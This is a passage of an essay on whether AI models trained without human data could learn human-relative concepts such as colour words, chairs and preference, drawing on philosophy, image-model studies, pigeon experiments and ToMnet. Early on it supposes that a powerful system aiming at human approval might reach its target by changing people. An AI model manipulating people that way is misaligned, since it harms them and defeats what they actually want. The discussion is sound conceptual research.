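Adding "actual" deals with Blackburn's case, but Peter Railton thinks it gives the wrong answer in others. He imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, though neither knows it, and with a stranger called Bill, whose conversation he would find more rewarding. If goodness depends on what present-day people approve of, it is apparently better for Ed to talk to Ethan. Railton thinks Bill is the better choice from Ed's point of view. He treats "good" more like "bitter", since the same food can be bitter to one person and sweet to another. A drawback of this view is that cruelty to animals counts as good for any population that approves of it.

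We do not need to settle this dispute to answer the question about training data. If a concept refers to actual people, its boundary may stay the same when people change, but nobody can find that boundary without knowing what actual people are like. So the useful test is whether the boundary would have been different if people had been different all along. By that test, red is human-relative whichever side is right. The dispute does matter, however, for a powerful system that aims at whatever people approve of, because the system could achieve its target by changing people unless the target refers to people as they actually are.

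### Nagel's Martian

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel wrote that a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision could understand rainbows, lightning and clouds as physical phenomena, but could never understand the human concepts of them.

The Martian could work out that raindrops return sunlight most strongly at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, with the angle varying slightly by wavelength. It would find no bands, because the wavelengths run continuously across the bow. People see bands because of how their visual systems process the light. But with enough data on human vision, the Martian could calculate roughly where people would report red ending and orange beginning, and so sort the light much as they do.

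If having a concept means grouping cases and predicting with it, the Martian now has the human concept of a rainbow, or something close. Nagel meant more than this by understanding a concept. The Martian would still not know what a rainbow looks like to a person, and could not learn this by measuring receptors. That loss seems harmless for rainbows but is more worrying for pain, because a mind could perfectly sort painful states from painless ones and have no idea why pain bothers anyone. However, a system that only has to avoid causing pain may only need to be able to sort them.

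### Yudkowsky's gradation

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth guessed that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky differ mainly over the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thought Yudkowsky basically rejects. Wentworth cited Yudkowsky's earlier statement that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky took a milder position in the discussion, saying he expects some agreement between human and AI concepts where they serve only to predict the natural world. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement about affordances, meaning what an object allows a creature with a given body to do, and much larger differences for concepts that involve facts about the AI's own internals.

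His example is "easy to understand". An AI might lack this notion altogether, rather than just draw its boundary in a different place, because easiness is not in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them, or only into those it can predict and those it cannot. He allows that the idea may be general enough for some counterpart to exist. But he also counts human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective, so if he is right, the concepts that matter most for safety are among those an AI is least likely to share.

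Asked for examples, he called "easy to understand", "appealing" and "native representation" (native to the speaker) reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" non-reflective. One participant disagreed about "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple were never married, while someone else would say that they were. The answer seems to depend on the speaker's internals, specifically how much weight the speaker gives to religion and law.

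I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. The priest and his opponent could agree that the marriage was void under canon law and, until the divorce, valid under civil law. Once they specify which law they mean, the answer no longer depends on who is speaking, even if they still disagree about which law should define "marriage". No similar specification can make "easy to understand" independent of the speaker, because the standard is the speaker's own effort. But marriage is still human-relative, since people wrote and accept both sets of rules. Its absence from the reflective list is therefore no reason to expect a model trained without human data to have the concept.

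*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* seems to reverse Yudkowsky's order, but it addresses a different question. It predicts that an advanced AI will probably keep ordinary concepts of dogs, tables and chairs but replace our concepts in physics and mathematics with strange new ones. After all, physics has changed enormously since the ancient Greeks, and the concept of a dog has not. The prediction about dogs and chairs assumes that the system has already learned to pick out the same things we do, and concerns whether its concept will drift as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky is asking whether the system would have the human concept in the first place. A model might never form the concept of a chair without human data, yet keep it indefinitely once somebody had taught it.

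### Could an outside observer learn all this?

Several participants in the same discussion replied to Yudkowsky that human values depend on human internals, but those internals are facts about the world like any others. One remarked that he could probably learn to predict what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand, and what it values, without consulting his own feelings. Another argued that any system that has to predict people will represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Wentworth partly agreed. He wrote that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though such a mind would not use it as humans do.

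The reply seems right about reflective concepts. A person who calls a proof easy is applying an internal standard, but to an observer that person is part of the environment. The observer's concept is "easy for people", which is no harder to understand than "digestible by cows".

One objection is that human concepts are not simply there to be found. A commenter compared people to a thermostat, whose behaviour is equally consistent with the goal of keeping its sensor, the room or the whole world at 20°C. An observer has to choose an interpretation, and a superintelligent AI might have to do the same with us. The comparison is useful but probably too pessimistic, because people do far more than a thermostat does. They correct each other, explain themselves and argue over borderline cases. Each of these rules out some interpretations, though I doubt that together they rule out all but one.

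Wentworth illustrates another difficulty with a deliberately extreme example, an AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. Its model simulates every human, so it can predict whatever people will say about companies or marriages, but it never groups things as people do. An AI's model can contain facts about humans in a form that nobody could use to instruct the AI.

Both objections concern a system that observes people. A simpler limit is that the reply is about what an observer could learn, and a model trained without human data has not observed anyone. The reply shows that human-relative concepts can be learned from the right data, but not how much data that would take.

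### Human-relative, value-laden and agent-general

A concept can matter to people without being human-relative. Whether it is human-relative is a separate question from whether it is value-laden, as harm is, and from whether it is agent-general, meaning that it applies to any goal-directed system, human or not. All eight combinations of these three properties have examples, though some of the examples are open to argument.

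| Human-relative | Value-laden | Agent-general | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Electron |
| Yes | No | No | Chair |
| No | Yes | No | Moral wrongness, on Smith's account |
| No | No | Yes | Goal |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delicious |
| Yes | No | Yes | Superhuman (better at a task than any person) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Setback |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Aligned with what people want |

A setback is bad only for the agent that suffers it. Calling something a setback for a burglar does not imply that other people should regret it.

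The most disputed entry is moral wrongness. Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, argues that people think of morality as binding on any rational creature. He takes up Philippa Foot's example of the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. If asked why they loved that city and not Berlin, they could have said only that they grew up there, and the answer would not have troubled them. People who fight for justice would not be content with such an answer, and look for reasons that should persuade anyone capable of asking the question. By contrast, people who disagree about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter can usually put it down to taste.

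Smith describes how people conceive of moral requirements, and he allows that there may not be any. Blackburn thinks that the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable is illusory, and that moral considerations move people only through desires they happen to have. If Smith has the concept right and such requirements exist, a model could in principle discover what is morally wrong without observing any humans. If Blackburn is right, the model would have to know what people care about. Philosophers have not settled which view is correct, so it would be unwise to build a system that relied on Smith's.

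### What the training data would have to contain

When a concept depends on human senses or bodies, the human information it requires is the easiest kind to supply. Engineers could give a model the sensitivity curves of the eye, the lengths of human limbs and the range of each joint as a table of numbers, without showing it a person doing anything.

Anatomy does not show what people do with their bodies, so concepts that depend on purposes require evidence of use. Recordings of people at home would provide it. Worn furniture in a warehouse with no people might also provide some, since the wear shows where people sat.

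Learning a concept that rests on social practice requires records of a particular group at a particular time, including the words or signals its members use to show what they accept. A complete physical scan of a banknote and its owner's body would not show whether shops still take the note. A model could learn from another society's data that people use money, but not which objects this group treats as money.

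For reflective concepts, developers could try to build a model whose limits resemble ours, so that roughly the same things are easy for it as for people. Otherwise the data would have to show how long people take over a problem, what mistakes they make and where they give up. Finished textbooks and working machines are poor evidence of these difficulties because they mostly record successes. A model that learned from such data would have two notions of easiness, one for people and one for itself. Its developers would need to check which one it used when they asked for a plan that was easy to understand.

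## Furniture: concepts defined by human bodies and purposes

It is hard to define a chair by its parts. A beanbag chair has no legs, seat or back, and an office chair stands on a single column, while a small stepladder has legs, a flat step and an upright behind it but isn't a chair. In his chapter *The Function of Structures*, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky finds little that all chairs share except their intended use. Yet "something you can sit on" is also an inadequate definition, because it doesn't help anyone recognise a chair or work out which part to sit on.

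Minsky proposes keeping both descriptions and connecting each part of the chair to the bodily need it serves. For example, the seat takes the sitter's weight, and the legs hold it at a height where the knees can bend. Someone who doesn't know these connections might crawl under the chair or try to wear it. Knowing them also lets a person see that a box will do as a chair if it is the right height and the sitter can manage without a backrest.

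A model that had learned only physics could have the structural half of the concept of furniture, but it would lack information about the needs of the human body. The question is how much information that is.

### A seat in a hundred bits

The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the idea of affordances, or what a thing lets a given body do. In *The Meaningful Environment*, he contrasts the world of physics, which contains no meaningful things, with the world an animal lives in, where the animal can discover meanings. On his account, a surface lets a person sit if it is horizontal, flat, rigid, large enough and about as high as the person's knees. Its colour and texture don't matter, and both a rock ledge and a couch can qualify.

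A physics model could represent every item on that list. To turn the list into a concept, someone has to specify which of the model's variables matter and what their limits are. Suppose the model covers surfaces up to 3.2 metres above the ground. Dividing that range into 5-centimetre steps gives 64 (2⁶) steps, so picking one takes 6 bits. Each of the other limits takes about as many.

| What to specify | Precision | Bits |
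|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest seat height | 5 cm in 3.2 m, twice | 12 |
| Smallest width and smallest depth | 5 cm in 3.2 m, twice | 12 |
| Free space needed above the seat | 5 cm in 3.2 m | 6 |
| Steepest slope | about 3° in 90° | 5 |
| Load the surface must bear | one of 32 levels | 5 |
| Which six of the model's 1,000 variables these are | 10 bits each | 60 |

The total is about 100 bits, of which only 40 describe people. Roughly 7,400 labelled examples would be enough to teach the concept, by the learning bound in the first section with both error settings at 1 percent. An engineer who could read the model's variables would need no examples, since she could type in the numbers. The estimate assumes the model has a variable for something like "height above the floor in front". If the model tracked only particles, the description would need many more bits.

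These limits suit an average adult. A child's knees are lower, so it would be better to state the seat's height as a proportion of the sitter's lower leg. The description then contains very little that is specifically human and covers toddlers, adults and chimpanzees, with a few measurements needed for each new body.

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own environment, made up of what it perceives and what it acts on. Three of the book's drawings show the same room, coloured to mark what a human, a dog and a fly can do with each object. The room has a laid table, chairs, a sofa, a desk, a bookcase and a lamp. For the human, nearly every object has its own use. The dog can sit on some things, eat others and run across the floor, but the desk and bookcase are only obstacles. The fly can walk on almost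 every surface, and only the lamp and the food and drink stand out to it.

Uexküll also described a dog that had learned to jump onto a chair at the command "chair". When the experimenter took the chair away, the dog used other things as seats, including some that suited a dog but that no person would choose. The dog had learned the command from people but judged what counted as a chair by what suited its own body. A model taught with a few hundred pictures of chairs could make a similar mistake if it had no information about who was supposed to sit on them.

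Body measurements are also insufficient because they imply far more affordances than people care about. In *The Theory of Meaning* (1982 in English), Uexküll describes a stone that supported walkers' feet while it lay in a road and became a missile when he picked it up to throw at a dog. The same stone could crack a nut, hold a door open or weigh down a tarpaulin. A model given the dimensions of the human hand could work out all of these uses and many more that nobody has ever wanted. If there were a million, specifying the one people care about would take only 20 bits, but a model with no other information about people couldn't guess which one it was.

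### Chairs that nobody can sit on

Whether something is a chair doesn't depend only on whether a person can sit on it. Boulders, stairs and low walls all pass the hundred-bit test, but they aren't chairs. A doll's chair and a chair with a missing leg fail it but are still chairs. A designer might also build a chair out of folded paper for an exhibition, knowing that it couldn't support a person. A stone throne may pass, but its main purpose is to show who is king, and the same block of stone in a park would be a bench.

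A longer description could deal with these cases one at a time, allowing for scale so that the doll's chair counts and for repair so that the broken one does. But each addition takes more bits, and the additions have nothing physical in common. The objects are linked by their history, since in every case somebody set out to make a chair.

The philosopher Amie Thomasson builds a theory of artefacts on that fact. On her view, something belongs to an artefact kind only if its maker intended to make a thing of that kind and largely succeeded. The maker needs a reasonably accurate idea of what such things are, and if other people have made them before, the idea must largely match theirs. The broken chair qualifies because its maker succeeded before the leg came off. The paper chair qualifies if its designer meant to give it the features by which people recognise chairs, and managed to. The boulder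 does not qualify, even if a shepherd sits on it every day. The doll's chair qualifies if its maker meant to produce a very small chair, but not if they meant to produce a model of one. This seems about right, since people do find that case unclear.

Her theory implies that makers as a group cannot be badly wrong about what chairs are, because their ideas help determine what counts as a chair, much as what counts as money depends on what a group accepts. Chemists, by contrast, could have been entirely wrong about gold.

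One objection to Thomasson's theory concerns things people use but did not make. Suppose a family has used a tree stump as a seat at dinner for forty years. They call it grandfather's chair, and it has a place at the table like the other chairs. Under a theory based on use, the stump would be a chair, but under Thomasson's it would only serve as one. Automated production is also awkward for her theory, because a program could design a chair and a robot build it without anybody having that chair in mind. She could answer that whoever set up the factory intended it to produce chairs, but this answer gets weaker as the system makes more of the decisions.

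For a model trained without human data, it matters little whether makers or users determine what counts as a chair. Either way, the model lacks information about people's plans and habits, which no measurement of the object or the human body contains. If the model already represented agents that make things for a purpose, "made for people to sit on" would be a short addition to the hundred bits, but if it had never observed an agent, the phrase would correspond to nothing in the model.

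Manufactured objects carry traces of their makers. A warehouse of furniture, with no people in it, contains thousands of near copies with legs of equal length, right angles and screw threads. Designers imitate one another, so chairs fall into clusters in a way that boulders do not. A model shown the warehouse could find these clusters without learning why they exist. It might well group a doll's chair with full-sized ones because their proportions match.

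The concept of furniture is harder to learn without observing humans than the concept of a chair. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the features of everyday objects and the movements they make when using them. People listed many features and movements common to chairs, but very few common to all furniture. Beds, wardrobes and coffee tables differ in shape and use. They are grouped together because they are movable and equip a room for living in, so a model would need some notion of how people live indoors to have a reason to group them.

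### Colour names

Colour concepts raise the same two questions, about what the human body contributes and what human purposes add. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue in *The Embodied Mind* that bodies and brains determine which categories people have, and colour is their leading example. Red has a centre, with purplish and orangish reds around it. They attribute this structure to how nerve cells respond, not to anything in the surfaces people see as red. They also deny that the world comes divided into categories at all. Colour can't support so broad a claim, given that the chemistry models in the second section recovered much of the periodic table from calculations about atoms.

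Researchers have used artificial agents to find out how much of human colour naming follows from human vision. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had two neural networks play a game with 330 colour chips. A "speaker" network received one chip and sent one of 1,024 meaningless words to a "listener" network, which then had to pick that chip from a pair. The training rewarded only correct choices and did not specify how to divide up the colours.

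Chaabouni and colleagues compared the results with 108 languages from the World Color Survey, which recorded how people in non-industrial societies name the same chips. They measured each system's complexity (how many bits its words carry about the colours) and its accuracy (how well a listener can recover what the speaker meant). The networks' systems were about as simple as human languages and, like them, about as accurate as possible for their complexity. This simplicity depended on the networks using separate words. When the researchers let them send smoother signals during training, the systems became more complex and eventually less efficient.

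They conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on specifically human biology. This may be true of efficiency, but the networks did receive information about human biology, because they received each chip as three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Agents with raw spectra, or with a pigeon's four types of colour receptor, would have started from different distances. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, a more recent study of the same kind, also gives its agents CIELAB colours.

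Even the distances people perceive between colours do not settle where the boundaries between colour words go. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems of three to ten colour words by placing category centres at random in CIELAB, a colour space that approximates those distances. These systems tended to be more efficient than human languages, but 38 percent did not closely resemble any language in the survey. The researchers then had networks play a naming game and pass their words on to new networks, which learned from a sample of 300 named chips. After many generations, the systems were efficient and tended to look more human than the random ones. Using only the game or only the passing on worked less well. Human colour words therefore seem to get some of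 their character from how each generation learns them from the last, a process a model could reproduce without observing people.

In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026), Zhang, Ürker and colleagues first taught networks English colour words from about 12,400 descriptions that people had given in a similar game, then trained the networks to play it with one another. The networks played well, but their categories became less human-like. The colours they called "green" no longer formed one compact region, as human categories typically do. One likely reason is that a speaker and listener that play only with each other can settle on private conventions. Regions became more compact when a speaker played with as many as 30 listeners, and the most human-like vocabularies came from combining several listeners with extra practice on rare words.

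The earlier prediction that an AI would keep the concepts of dogs and chairs once it had them assumes that later training doesn't change them. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned colour words from people, but their use of those words moved away from human usage when they were rewarded only for success at the game. This drift is a risk for anyone who plans to teach a model human concepts after it has learned everything else.

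Purposes also affect colour categories. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and replaced its last layer. They trained only the new layer, teaching it to sort coloured words into a few narrow bands of hue. Then they tested the network on all the hues in between, and repeated the procedure with the bands in slightly different places. The borders between colours mostly stayed in the same places, about seven around the hue circle, whereas they should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth scale. The borders also largely agreed with those that ten human observers drew in a similar task.

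When de Vries and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, it did not divide hues the way people do. The images alone were therefore not enough, and learning to recognise objects seems to have made the difference. However, people had chosen the 1,000 kinds of object, and the photographs came from cameras matched to human colour vision.

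### Image models and human judgements of similarity

The best evidence on furniture itself comes from THINGS, a collection of images covering 1,854 kinds of object, including animals, food, tools and furniture. About 12,000 people looked at three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out, making 4.7 million choices in total. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how similar any two objects seem to people, and compare that with how close together an image model places them.

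The usual comparison calculates the correlation between the two tables of distances. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a model can do well on this by separating animals from vehicles, even if it gets the details within each group wrong. Their own test is much harder. They tried to match objects between human judgements and image models using only the distances between the objects, and counted how many were paired with themselves. This is like matching the same 1,854 towns on two maps without names, which someone could do if the maps agreed closely enough.

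The study tested 24 trained models and three untrained ones. Some learned from images that people had labelled, while CLIP models learned to match pictures with their captions. The self-supervised models learned from images alone, for example by recognising two altered versions of the same picture or by filling in missing patches. On the usual correlation, most of the self-supervised models scored around 0.4, the same as the models trained on labels, and CLIP models scored about 0.5. The matching test separated the groups far more clearly. The best CLIP models paired about 20 percent of the objects correctly, and some of the label-trained models paired about 10 percent. No self-supervised model did better than chance, and their highest score, 1.46 percent, came from picking the best of 500 attempts.

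Still, the self-supervised models had learned something about broad categories. Takahashi and colleagues sorted each model's objects into clusters. The clusters from self-supervised models that compare altered pictures matched human categories such as furniture, clothing and food about as well as those from the label-trained models. A model that learns from photographs without any words may therefore group furniture roughly, while missing most of what people know about how one piece relates to another. The test probably exaggerates the gap, because the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning rather than appearance. The models also differed in design and training images, which the researchers could not fully control.

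*Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with the same architecture: MoCo, which learned from images alone; ResNet-50, which learned from images with one-word labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned from images with sentences. On three sets of objects, including 720 from THINGS, agreement with human similarity judgements was lowest for MoCo and highest for CLIP. But CLIP had also learned from far more images. The paper describes earlier work in which CLIP's advantage in predicting brain activity shrank when it was compared with a model trained on the same images without captions.

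Other evidence comes from 33 stroke patients. The more damage a patient had to the connections between the visual cortex and a left-hemisphere language area, the worse CLIP predicted activity in the visual cortex, and the better MoCo did. If language shapes how people see objects, then human vision that has lost its link to language lacks some of the same things as a model trained without language, such as MoCo. That part of the gap between the model and typical human vision would have more to do with how people talk than with how they use chairs.

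Training on labels does not remove the difference entirely. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) had VGG-16, a network trained on labelled photographs, do the odd-one-out task 20 million times. They worked out which properties best explained its choices and did the same for people, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for humans. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as being food or belonging in a home. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or about both appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias. So a network can learn to name a chair correctly while relying on different features from the ones that matter to people.

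Two studies from May 2026 complicate this picture. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into as few as eight very broad classes. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, and better than every large model the study tested, including CLIP. The advantage over 1,000-class training remained when the broad-class networks were trained on only 10,000 images, about 1 percent of the full set. Even with 64 classes, the largest number in the study, 10,000 labels contain at most 60,000 bits, which is less than a few pages of text.

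In their main experiments, Mehta and Bonner took the labels from models such as CLIP, by splitting the images along the directions in which the model's representations varied most. CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captions, so the labels depended on a good deal of human effort. Splitting the images by raw pixel values gave poor results. In another version, they defined the eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, indoor or outdoor, and whether the object fits in the hands. Training on these classes also matched human similarity judgments better than 1,000-class training did. The last distinction is an affordance, and the first is close to Thomasson's question of whether somebody made the thing. A little information about bodies and makers seems to help a lot, at least for broad categories.

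Mehta and Bonner also saw similar trends when they took the labels from DINOv3, a self-supervised model. This suggests that photographs contain much of the coarse structure even when nobody has named it. The result is consistent with the near-chance matching, because they used the ordinary correlation, which broad groupings strongly influence.

The other study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* by Mahner, Lam and colleagues, looked for dimensions that recur across 162 image models. The researchers described each model with 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it appeared in the other models. Raters judged 80 percent of the most widely shared dimensions to be at least partly about meaning, but could not make sense of 78 percent of the least shared. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of people's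 odd-one-out choices correctly, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. Neither architecture nor the number of training images explained which models had more of the shared dimensions, and captions made no clear difference.

Models with different aims converge on concepts that people understand, but this is weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than it looks, because all these models learned from photographs that people took, mostly of things that people made or cared about. The photographer has already picked each chair out from its surroundings, and a model that learns by comparing photographs inherits that choice. Mahner, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks people find useful and that their test images show everyday objects. In a small comparison of models that differed only in their training images,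 one trained only on faces shared about half as much with the others as those trained on varied objects did. A fairer test for our question would be to train a model on footage from forests and reefs before showing it the 1,854 objects.

### Pigeons and chairs

Pigeons do not use chairs as people do, and they do not learn from captions. In 1988, the psychologists Ramesh Bhatt, Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to sort photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking a different key for each category, with food as the reward for correct choices. The birds then sorted new photographs well above the 25 percent expected by chance, though less accurately than the familiar ones. The introduction to *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, an experimental study of monkeys and humans, also lists chairs and cars among the man-made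 things that animals can learn to sort.

Pigeons can learn to sort almost anything, so their success at sorting chairs is weak evidence that chairs form a natural group. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes pigeons that distinguished cubist from impressionist paintings, and benign from malignant breast tissue. In a more informative 1988 experiment from the same laboratory, each key stood for an arbitrary mix of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Pigeons learned these mixed sets more slowly than the real categories. Unlike the collector's stones in the first section, photographs of chairs must therefore share something that a bird's visual system can detect.

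*Mechanisms of object recognition* recounts another experiment, which depended less on teaching. Astley and Wasserman rewarded pigeons for pecking at certain photographs from one category and watched how they responded to other photographs that earned nothing. Early on, the birds also pecked a lot at unrewarded photographs from the same category, which suggests that they already saw those photographs as similar. The effect faded as the birds learned which individual photographs brought food.

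The pigeons in the chair experiment still depended on people, who took the photographs, decided which ones belonged together and gave out the food. The birds probably learned what chairs look like, without learning Minsky's connection between the seat and a sitter. Showing the trained birds a doll's chair and an upturned crate of the right height for sitting could test this. If they had learned only the look, they should peck the chair key for the doll's chair and not for the crate.

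## Preference: a general concept with particular human content

Preference is an agent-general concept. The pigeons that learned to sort photographs of chairs did so for food, and an observer could tell that they preferred grain to no grain without knowing anything about people. If humans had evolved differently, they would want different things, but wanting would still be the same kind of relation between an agent and an outcome. A model could therefore have the concept of preference without knowing what humans in particular prefer, such as a firm mattress or a quiet street.

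### The same physics, different wants

A robot starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with an apple at the left end and a pear at the right. It can step left or right. Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. S is the set of possible states, each specifying where the robot is and which fruit is left. A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward the robot gets for taking action a in state s.

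Now put two robots in identical corridors. They share S, A and T and differ only in their rewards:

R₁(eat apple) = 1, R₁(eat pear) = 0

R₂(eat apple) = 0, R₂(eat pear) = 1.

The first robot goes left and the second goes right. Someone who knew S, A and T perfectly could say where a step to the left would take either robot, but not which of them would take it. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, build this separation into their notation. In their experiments a world consists of S, A and T, while the reward belongs to the agent, along with what the agent can see and how heavily it discounts the future. (Formal definitions of harm usually take a similar function, called utility, as given.)

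But the robots are also physical objects, and a complete description of their circuits would show which way each will turn. T omits this only because it treats the action as an input. A model that could simulate the circuits would predict both robots correctly without representing what either wants, so it is not obvious why a predictor would use the concept of preference.

### What Dennett's Martians miss

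In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that we predict people by treating them as rational agents. We work out what they ought to believe and want, given their situation, and expect them to act accordingly. He considers Robert Nozick's objection that Martians who knew enough physics to predict Wall Street particle by particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute them to a thermostat. Beliefs and desires would then seem to be only a prediction aid for creatures who are worse at physics.

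Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. If the Martians don't notice this, they miss something real about the world they are predicting.

He then imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, and the Earthling overhears that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the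 car slows at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that such a pattern is real when some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, but if they form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. This applies the idea of description length from the first section to data. The pattern is real even if nobody has found the short description, and creatures with other senses or interests may see patterns that we miss.

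Agents pass this test easily. There are about 24 billion ways to place one agent and four different objects on an 11-by-11 grid, so a table of the agent's next move in each case would need that many entries. The description "takes the shortest route to the pink object" produces the same table from a short planning routine and two bits to specify which object the agent wants. Describing another agent takes only two more bits, because the routine can stay the same.

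A predictor with unlimited computing power could still do without the concept of preference. In the contest, the Martian predicts as well as the Earthling, and could even discover the stockbroker's pattern by simulating other finger movements and finding that the market did not change. Nozick's objection therefore succeeds as an argument about what prediction strictly requires. But no real model has unlimited computing power, and limited memory forces it to find a representation shorter than a table with billions of entries. We should therefore expect a concept of preference to appear in models that must predict many goal-directed agents, and have much less reason to expect it in models that rarely have to predict any.

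Dennett also argues that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they failed to apply them to us. They observe, theorise and communicate, so they must see themselves and one another as having beliefs and desires. This argument is less convincing for a world model, which need not communicate with anyone, and somewhat more convincing for an agent that competes with others. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts an experiment with chimpanzees in which a subordinate animal goes for food that a dominant one cannot see. The artificial subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food out of the dominant agent's sight and lost 1,000 for eating it in view. It learned by trial and error to take account of where the dominant agent was looking.

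### An observer that learned from artificial agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran the founding experiments on whether a network can learn to represent other agents just by watching them. Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind, so the researchers named their network ToMnet. It never observed a person, only agents that could move in four directions or stay still in 11 by 11 grids containing walls and coloured objects.

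ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers, called its character. The second does the same for the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode. The third combines these summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next step, which object it will take and where it will spend its time. Because it trains on many different agents, the network has to learn both what they have in common and how to characterise a new one from little evidence.

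In the experiment on goals, each agent had its own fixed rewards for four objects, and usually one object carried nearly all the reward. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, and walking into a wall reduced it by 0.05. The agents calculated and followed the best possible route. Given an agent's path through one maze, ToMnet could predict fairly well what the same agent would do in another. In a harder version, it received only a single step from each of up to ten past mazes, and its predictions improved as the number of mazes rose. Even with no past mazes, it predicted that an agent would leave a corner, or take an object if that was the only one within reach.

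The researchers did not give ToMnet the agents' rewards or train it to predict them. But when they limited its summary of each agent's character to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar summaries. This happened even when the network's only task was to predict an agent's next step.

Some agents incurred a much higher penalty of 0.5 for each step, so they generally took whatever was nearest. ToMnet learned to recognise them from a single episode. If an agent had made a long trip to reach an orange object, the network predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network inferred with less confidence that the agent preferred that object, and predicted that it would again take a nearby one. So ToMnet could distinguish, at least roughly, between objects an agent preferred and objects that were merely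 convenient.

A later experiment, in which the agents were themselves trained neural networks, showed that ToMnet used the character summary to make its predictions. The full version's error in predicting which object an agent would take was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for a version without either summary. When the researchers gave the full version a different agent's character summary, the error rose to 0.78. This resembles the first section's test for having a concept in the strict sense, which was to change the variable and see whether the predictions change. The result also shows that a network can make much worse predictions with wrong information about what an agent wants than with none.

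The researchers also built a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. In the original, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, agents could see only the 5-by-5 area around them. They had to step on a star before collecting the object they wanted, and this step had a one in ten chance of making the other objects swap places. Agents that saw the swap usually did not turn back to where their object had been, while agents too far away to see it turned back there.

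ToMnet was shown the entire grid, including the swap, and still predicted both reactions, though it was less exact about where the agent's view ended. It did so even when trained without swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute little of this to the network's design. They think an observer can learn that others act on their own picture of the world just by watching competent agents with limited sight.

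ToMnet needed extra training to state what an agent believed. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubt that this method will work outside such simple worlds. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an observer that also acts can get the labels from its own decisions. The model in that paper learned to predict others' actions accurately sooner when it also learned to attribute beliefs, which helped even when the other agent had a different body. A machine might therefore learn the concept of belief without human reports.

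ToMnet's input contained a separate layer for each kind of object, so it never had to learn what the agents' preferences were about. Many human wants, however, concern things such as privacy, which no sensor labels in advance.

### When the agents are unfamiliar

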